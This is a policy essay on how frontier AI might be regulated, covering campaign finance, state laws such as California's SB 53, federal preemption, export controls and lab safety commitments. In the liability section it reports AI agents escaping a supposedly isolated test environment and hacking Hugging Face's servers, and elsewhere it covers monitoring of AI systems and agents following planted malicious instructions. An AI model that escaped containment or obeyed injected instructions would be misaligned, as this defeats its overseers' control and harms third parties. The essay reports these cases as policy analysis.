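The Frontier Institute and its allies sued within two days of the vote. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three Montana chambers brought a second case, which the court joined to the first, and a third group of plaintiffs followed on 16 November. The plaintiffs want a judge to block the law before January. Even a reform that wins two-thirds of the vote can depend on officials who dislike it to defend it in court. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, has declined to defend the law (Ambarian, 2026, *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*). The Trump administration likewise declined to defend the party spending limits that the Supreme Court struck down in June, so the justices had to appoint an outside lawyer to argue for the limits.

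### Public financing

Public financing gives candidates another source of money without restricting private spending. Because *Buckley* upheld it, Congress or a state could adopt it without a new constitutional theory.

Seattle has the best-known voucher system. Since 2017 the city has sent residents four $25 vouchers that they can give to city candidates who accept spending limits. Griffith and Noonen (2022) estimated in *The effects of public campaign funding* that the programme increased the number of donors by about 350% and total contributions by about 53%. The programme also brought more candidates into city races. These are large effects on who funds campaigns. Lessig, who is concerned about politicians' dependence on their funders, has long proposed vouchers for Congress.

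The vouchers did not keep corporate money out of Seattle's elections. In 2019 Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business committee active in the city council races. Most of the candidates the committee supported lost, perhaps because Amazon's gift became a campaign issue. This is some evidence that publicly funded candidates can win against corporate-funded opposition, though one election in a left-leaning city does not show how often they would.

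New York State gives matching funds to legislative candidates who join its programme. A local resident's gift of $250 can bring in $2,300 of public money. Alex Bores served in that legislature, but in 2026 he was running for Congress, and congressional candidates have no such programme. The For the People Act, which the US House passed in 2021 and the Senate blocked, would have matched gifts of up to $200 six to one. Under that formula, 2,000 supporters giving $200 each would have brought a candidate $400,000 in donations and $2.4 million in public funds, compared with the $8 million or so that Leading the Future spent against Bores.

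A government cannot close that gap by giving more money to candidates who come under attack. Arizona tried, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that extra public funds triggered by an opponent's spending burden the opponent's speech. WVPE's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026) lists the decision among those that have loosened campaign finance law since 2010. Public money might still have helped Bores answer attacks without turning to another group of rich donors. It would have done less to counter Leading the Future's warning to other legislators, who would still face the same advertisements.

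Some taxpayers object to funding candidates they oppose. Public money also attracts fraud. Arizona's attorney general is investigating whether three candidates in 2026 used false $5 donations to qualify for millions in public funds, according to Mondaq's *Compliance Notes*. At least six people listed as donors denied donating. Vouchers reduce that risk, because a city can check each one against its list of residents, but they cost more to run.

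### Limits on government contractors

In November 2026, Michigan voters approved a measure that bars companies with more than $250,000 a year in state contracts from contributing to state candidates, or to the parties and political action committees that support them. Local contractors face a parallel ban in local races. The ban runs from the start of contract negotiations until 18 months after the contract ends. It also covers a contractor's directors, top executives, owners of 5% or more and their immediate families. The measure was due to take effect on 3 December 2026, but the state cannot enforce the ban until June 2028.

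Contractor rules fit the quid pro quo test well, because a company that depends on officials for a contract has an obvious reason to buy a favour. But Michigan's measure has large gaps. Its main targets include committees tied to a health insurer, a cable company and two energy companies, according to *A ballot fight over corporate money in Michigan politics* (Arshad, 2026). BridgeDetroit reports that the measure generally does not cover out-of-state interests unless they hold a large state contract. It would have affected an AI developer only if that developer sold services to Michigan's government, and it does not apply to congressional races.

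A federal version could do much more. Federal law already bars companies with federal contracts from contributing to federal candidates, parties and political committees, and in 2015 an appeals court upheld the part covering candidates and parties. But a contractor's executives can still give their own money. OpenAI won a contract with the US Defense Department in 2025. If the federal ban had covered executives, as Michigan's does, and gifts to super PACs, Brockman could not have funded Leading the Future while OpenAI held that contract. Few proposals besides an amendment and a cap like Maine's would reach the individual donors who matter most in AI politics.

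The free-speech objection is that executives do not give up their political rights when their company sells software to the government. Michigan's inclusion of family members strengthens the objection. Defenders can reply that a ban on the company alone achieves little if its president can donate the same money. Courts would probably accept a ban on executives' gifts to candidates more readily than a ban on their gifts to super PACs, which *SpeechNow* still protects.

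### Disclosure

Courts have been more willing to uphold laws that only require disclosure of who is paying. *Citizens United* itself upheld disclosure rules, and the majority in June 2026 cited disclosure as one reason other limits were unnecessary. On 30 September a federal appeals court upheld an Arizona law that requires groups that spend more than $50,000 on a statewide race to name anyone who gave at least $5,000 and to trace the money to its original source (*Appeals court upholds Arizona's anti-dark-money law*). One of the three judges dissented, arguing that the First Amendment protects anonymous political speech.

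A federal law of this kind could have revealed the source of at least $30 million of Public First Action's money, to the extent that the group spent it on elections. It would not have reduced the total by itself. Super PACs already name their donors, and that publicity may have helped persuade Brockman to drop his second gift to Leading the Future.

### When a federal limit could take effect

The earliest that any of these measures could restrict spending on federal elections is 1 January 2027, when Montana's initiative takes effect. For that to happen, a judge would have to let the law stand and accept that it covers congressional races. Even then, it would apply only in Montana and only to organisations.

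Maine's case is the quickest route to a nationwide limit. Federal law still limits gifts to political committees to $5,000 a year, and *SpeechNow* only stopped the government from applying that limit to groups that spend independently. If the Supreme Court rejected *SpeechNow*, Congress would not need to pass a new law. If the appeals court rules early in 2027 and the Supreme Court takes the case that year, it could decide by June 2028, in time for the last months of the presidential campaign. The chance of success is small, because reformers would need five votes from a Court that has just ruled against campaign finance limits by six to three.

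Court cases often take longer. The suit over party spending limits began on 4 November 2022, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits On Coordination*, and ended almost 44 months later. If the challenges to Montana's law took as long, they would reach a final ruling around July 2030. Other states would also have to copy the law, and Oregon's organisers do not expect to put their version to voters until 2028.

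| Route | What would have to happen first | Earliest effect on federal races |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate powers, in Montana | Courts refuse to block the law and apply it to federal races | January 2027 |
| Cap on gifts to super PACs | The Supreme Court rejects *SpeechNow* | June 2028 |
| Federal contractor or disclosure law | Congress passes a statute in 2027 and the president signs it | 2028 elections |
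| Federal public financing | Congress passes a statute and an agency sets up the programme | 2030 elections |
| Constitutional amendment | Two-thirds of Congress, 38 states and then a new statute | After 2030 |

The dates in the table are estimates that assume everything goes well. A contractor or disclosure law in 2027 would need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president whose party has generally opposed such laws. For a nationwide limit on AI donors, 2030 is a more realistic earliest date than 2028. If the median wait for transformative AI is four years, the simple model of the race gives about a 54% chance that it will not have arrived by July 2030, which is the chance that a limit passed by then would come first if the reformers win.

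## Passing AI laws through existing legislatures

Legislatures have passed AI laws under existing campaign finance rules, and some did so quickly. California's frontier law took effect about a year after its sponsor introduced the first version. A nationwide limit on AI donors, by comparison, is unlikely to take effect before 2030.

### From proposal to binding duty

Companies often have months or years to prepare after a legislature approves an AI law, so the table counts the time until duties start or, for the EU's rules on general-purpose models, until fines became possible.

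| Law | Count starts | Final approval | Duties or fines start | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2026 (fines) | 5 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6 years 7 months and 7 years 3 months |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | About 12 months |
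| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | About 22 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | May 2026 (Senate vote) | July 2026 | January 2027; audits January 2028 | At least 7 months; at least 19 for audits |
| Connecticut SB 5 | March 2026 (committee hearing) | After 7 May 2026 | — | — |

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators wrote most of them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Legislators can therefore add rules for a new technology while a slow legislative process is under way. The rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for the first year. In July 2026, EU legislators postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI, which covers areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices, a month before those duties were due to start.

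The American laws are narrower, and their sponsors could build on earlier attempts. California's governor vetoed a previous bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. California took 23 months, counting from when that bill was introduced.

The Illinois figures are minimums because the bill's official start date is misleading. SB 315 began in January 2025 as an amendment to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, and legislators later replaced its contents. The AI proposal also had its own bill, SB 3312, which went back to committee the day after the Senate passed SB 315, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* page. Connecticut's SB 5 covers much more than frontier models, so its row shows only how quickly the legislature acted.

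The delay between a law's passage and its first duties gives opponents another chance to weaken it. Colorado passed a broad AI act in May 2024 that never took effect. The state first delayed its start to June 2026, and then Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement based on notices to consumers, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts.

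Even so, most of these dates are early enough to matter under all but the shortest forecasts. If the median wait for transformative AI is four years from December 2026, the simple model of the race gives an 83% chance that Illinois' audits start before it arrives, and a 75% chance that the last of the EU's high-risk duties do. With a median of two years, the chances are 69% and 56%.

### What the frontier laws require

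California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers in nearly the same way. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois act as modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws. California's law applies to companies that have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, and it places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

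A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

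Developers must also report critical safety incidents. Illinois gives them 72 hours, or 24 in some cases, according to the sponsor's statement in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The Illinois law also protects employees who raise safety concerns. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, which DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) identifies as the law's main difference from the other two.

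These duties are mostly procedural. A developer must write, publish and follow a safety plan, but it largely decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. New York's legislature first passed a stricter version, which barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

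The fines are small for companies of this size. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* puts the maximum at $1 million per violation and $3 million for repeat violations. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so people harmed by a violation cannot sue under it.

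The EU's stricter rules require developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine companies that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, which can be billions of euros for the largest developers.

The American laws give outsiders information that companies could previously withhold. If a developer skips a pre-release test it promised in its published plan, a prosecutor can bring a case and an employee can report it with legal protection. Whether this prevents a catastrophe depends on how good the plans are and whether anyone checks them.

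### The United Kingdom

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Labour won a large majority that July, but its government has not introduced a frontier AI bill.

Institutional obstacles explain little of this delay. A one-party majority government doesn't need another party's agreement to pass a law, and Parliament can act quickly, as it did when it passed the Coronavirus Act within two weeks. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed AI legislation partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. Voting reform in New Zealand was similar, in that the government could have acted alone but had reasons not to.

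### Congress and the states

In the US Congress's best-known vote on AI, on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But many senators who rejected the moratorium were open to some form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who sponsored the amendment to remove the moratorium, later proposed a bill that combined preemption with protections for children and creators, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026).

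Republican leaders tried again that autumn and failed to get preemption into the annual defence bill. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Four days later, Butler (2025), who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, pointed out in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt them.

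The administration can also influence state legislatures directly. In Utah, a frontier AI bill proposed by Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader calling the bill "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia unseated a sitting state senator in June with 69.5% of the primary vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

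On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its framework called for protecting children, limiting energy costs and preempting state laws that burden AI development. States would keep their general consumer-protection laws and control over where companies build data centres. The administration opposed any new federal body with broad power to make AI rules.

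#### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal safety bill came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that they split it into 11 bills instead. The House Science Committee approved the ones assigned to it in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

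Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions separately on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
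| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | Pay for continuous assessment by an independent verification organisation |

A test that counts spending as well as revenue covers a heavily funded company with little to sell yet. The June draft's $500 million revenue test would have missed such a company. The bill would also go further than the state laws by letting a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

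Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could continue only if the Secretary made a fresh finding of danger. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, compared with $1 million a day for breaking the reporting rules. Companies could challenge orders in court. The bill would also limit other federal powers, because these orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

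The July version would have stopped states from imposing new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a redraft that uses "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

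In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By the end of November, Trahan had not published the full redraft. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one if it does not pass before 3 January 2027.

### Chip exports

Congress has come much closer to passing limits on the sale of AI chips to China. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling abroad, but congressional negotiators left it out of the defence bill in December 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a stronger bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, although the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

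By early November the Senate's version of the next defence bill contained the AI OVERWATCH Act and two related measures. Pressure to keep them grew after reports that US officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of working for Chinese intelligence. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the allegations unfounded. On 3 December, five weeks after the allegations were first reported, the last committee chairman who had to approve the measures did so.

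Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes the agreed text. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months, although a version circulated in November would have banned them permanently. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by firms in allied countries, such as ASML of the Netherlands. Negotiators softened it to let ASML keep servicing equipment already in China with US permission. As of 4 December neither chamber had passed the final defence bill, and its text was not yet public.

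Legislators had prepared the texts before the scandal, which helped. Putting the chip measures in the defence bill also made a veto much less attractive, because the president would have had to reject the whole military authorisation, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The administration instead helped to write parts of the measures.

When Congress attaches measures to a must-pass bill, a few leaders and committee chairmen settle the final wording in private, which gives the public and most members little time to object. Republican leaders tried to use the same method to preempt state AI laws in 2025. The chip measures control who can buy the hardware but impose no safety duties on American AI developers.

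### One national rule or many

Supporters of preemption object to the number of separate rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues that state rules can conflict. One state may require a service to verify users' ages while another limits the personal data it can collect to do so. Large companies can more easily afford lawyers to sort this out, and Schruers expects some services to leave states where compliance is too hard.

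The CCIA's count is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, because only three states have passed comprehensive frontier safety laws. The CCIA's chief economist also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Without faster adoption, more than nine-tenths of the saving would disappear.

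The three frontier laws are also similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that they have effectively created a national standard, because companies will offer their models in those states as well as the rest of the country. This weakens the claim that developers face a confusing patchwork of rules on catastrophic risk. It also gives supporters of a federal law a democratic argument, because people in the other 47 states live under a standard that their own representatives never voted on. Obernolte and Trahan's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Bloomberg Government, adds that the risks cross state lines and that a law written by both parties is more likely to survive a change of government.

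Opponents answer that states act sooner. States passed the three frontier laws while Congress passed none, and the federal drafts borrow heavily from the state laws. States can also try different rules, such as Illinois' audits, and others can see how they work before copying them. In June, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Fiefia, who signed it, said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" at a panel on 1 December.

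Opposition to preemption crosses party lines. The conservative congressman Chip Roy called it a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the safety advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the June draft would turn the states' minimum standard into a federal maximum.

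Several proposals would narrow the disagreement. Fiefia would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and catastrophic risk to the federal government. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. In a statement on Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, welcomed the July bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

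Floor preemption would protect the states' freedom to go further, but it would give companies little of the uniformity they want. It could also be hard to apply. Suppose federal law requires an incident report within 72 hours and a yearly audit, while a state requires a report within 24 hours and no audit. Judges could compare the two laws duty by duty and keep the state's faster deadline, or they could find the state law weaker as a whole and strike it down. Congress would have to specify which method to use.

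#### Whether to take a deal

Preemption affects when a federal law can pass because it is the main thing safety advocates can offer the industry in return for federal rules. Leicht, in *The Flood*, thinks the advocates' forceful rejection of the June draft was a reasonable bet but a damaging one. Carson's group, which has ties to the Public First network, ran ads against Trahan that attacked preemption and did not mention the draft's safety rules. Leicht accepts that the draft would probably have failed anyway, but he fears that politicians will now avoid proposing trade-offs at all.

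The advocates were betting that waiting would produce a better bill, and the text did improve. By November Trahan had accepted floor preemption and added duties on recursive self-improvement. But these changes may have driven away the bill's Republican co-author, and a stronger bill with fewer Republican votes is less likely to become law. Waiting was the right decision only if the next Congress passes a law at least as good as the June draft before the AI systems it was meant to govern arrive.

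### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. States may therefore continue to move faster than Congress.

Voters appear to want action on AI. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from earlier in the year in which 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a view shared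 by 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans.

The polls show a general wish for regulation more clearly than support for any particular bill. The exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, so it counted a voter angry about electricity prices the same as one afraid of losing control of AI. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres in November, which suggests that local effects account for much of the concern. A senator could respond to these voters with a law on electricity prices and leave frontier developers alone. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permits and energy costs that covers data centres.

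The Annenberg figure for Republicans may matter most, because Democrats cannot legislate alone. With 56 Senate seats, they need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. Trump, who remains president until January 2029, has resisted anything he thinks would slow the industry. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each house, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives even if every Democrat votes in favour.

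Trump might still sign a bill that he could present as his own. In the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats align their proposals with the March framework, though he doubts this would satisfy their voters. The FRONTIER Act already conflicts with the framework because it creates a new official with power to make rules for AI, and floor preemption moves it further from what the White House requested.

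Democrats have not agreed on a bill either. Besides the FRONTIER Act, members have proposed a required "kill switch" for AI systems, liability for hacking by AI agents, and a ban on superintelligence. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, thinks agreement is closest on disclosure and outside audits, which both safety advocates and the large developers support. Another obstacle is that many committees have a claim to the subject, and some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

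People close to the negotiations disagree about the prospects for federal legislation. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, sees "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress because the public is paying attention and state laws are pressuring federal legislators. At the panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers, the industry's representative, expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive.

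One way past a veto is to attach a frontier AI law to the next defence bill. If Congress did this in December 2027 and kept the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline for detailed rules, the rules would be ready around June 2028. Under the simple model, the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by then is 77% if the median wait from December 2026 is four years, and 59% if it is two. If supporters instead waited for a new president and had rules in place by the end of 2029, the chances would be 59% and 35%.

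## Existing government powers and company commitments

If Congress passes a frontier AI law, its detailed rules may not be ready before mid-2028. The president and federal agencies can act much sooner under existing statutes, and AI companies can change their conduct at any time.

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department require licences for exports that affect national security or foreign policy. The department does not have to ask for public comment first. It announced its first broad limits on selling advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022, and the main provisions took effect within two weeks. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad, because most advanced chips depend on American designs or equipment.

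Lau and colleagues describe two recent uses of export controls. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of helping to supply chips to China, on the Entity List, which makes it hard for listed companies to buy American technology. Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure.

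Officials can loosen export controls as quickly as they tighten them. In December 2025, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The chip measures in the defence bill would remove some of officials' discretion. Even strict export controls cannot make an American developer test or delay a model it trains at home.

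### Procurement and the Defense Production Act

Governments can also attach conditions to what they buy. On 23 July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A president could require an outside safety audit in the same way, but the condition would bind only companies that wanted government contracts.

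The government can use its buying power against safeguards, too. In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to comply. On 27 February Trump instead told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked these measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation.

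The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of others and hand over information about their industry. President Biden used the information power in an executive order on 30 October 2023. The order required developers to report the training of any model using more than 10^26 operations, along with the results of their safety tests, but did not require them to meet any safety standard. Congress wrote the act to increase production for national defence, so a court might not accept it as a basis for stopping production. Most of the act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them.

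### Consumer protection and liability

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, and it can demand documents before alleging a violation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions the FTC's industry-wide investigation of AI labs, which an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026. If a company claims to test its models in isolation and does not, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive. But it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the FTC Act, and it has no authority to license models or decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

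State attorneys general have similar powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which its agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he argues that the company's failure to secure its tests created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. He calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. At least eight states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT users, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

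Bonta did not need an AI statute to sue OpenAI, and he did so 118 days after the company announced the incident. The penalties may be small. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) puts them at $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, but a court could count violations in a way that produced a much larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the practices, and he wants a judge to order the company to change them. Such an order could matter far more than the penalties, but it may take years to obtain and would bind only OpenAI.

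People harmed by an AI system can also sue for damages. This gives developers a reason to be careful even where regulators don't know which precautions work best. The incentive is weakest for the largest disasters. If an accident did $5 trillion of damage and the developer was worth $1 trillion, victims would bear at least four-fifths of the loss whatever a court decided.

### Government testing

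The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models for security risks and dangerous capabilities. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In the evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without permission because anyone can download them, but it needs permission from developers that keep their models private. In June 2026 Trump ordered a system for government review of frontier models before release, but companies can choose whether to take part, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

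Britain's AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Ministers set up the institute inside a government department in 2023 without waiting for a statute. This let it start work quickly, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model or block a release. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to demand access to general-purpose models.

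### Safety frameworks

Most leading developers publish a safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. In a typical framework, the company names a dangerous capability, such as giving novices serious help with a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. The company promises stronger safeguards for any model that has the capability. It also sets the threshold for those safeguards, runs most of the tests and judges the results.

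Outside reviewers can find faults in this reasoning. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI research and development, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model, which METR thought was poor evidence about overall risk because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions, among other problems.

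Developers can also control what reviewers publish. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards. But METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report, so readers could not tell what it would have said otherwise.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, including for attempts to hack other systems, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would also assess the monitoring. An independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure staff fix any problems.

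Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test. A company could claim to have complied whether it let auditors read its training records for a year or hired a consultant to check paperwork for a week. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length, including the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

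The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies, alleging that they coordinated the pace of development. A statute could remove that risk by setting the standards or exempting safety agreements from antitrust law.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI made a more demanding promise to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

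Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Redactions can still prevent outsiders from checking a result, as happened with METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its AI.

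Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank cannot send them away.

Anthropic's other embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

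OpenAI offered narrower terms. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares two of their assessments with METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessment | Subject and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Similar to an employee's, with set exceptions | No veto; redactions in set categories |
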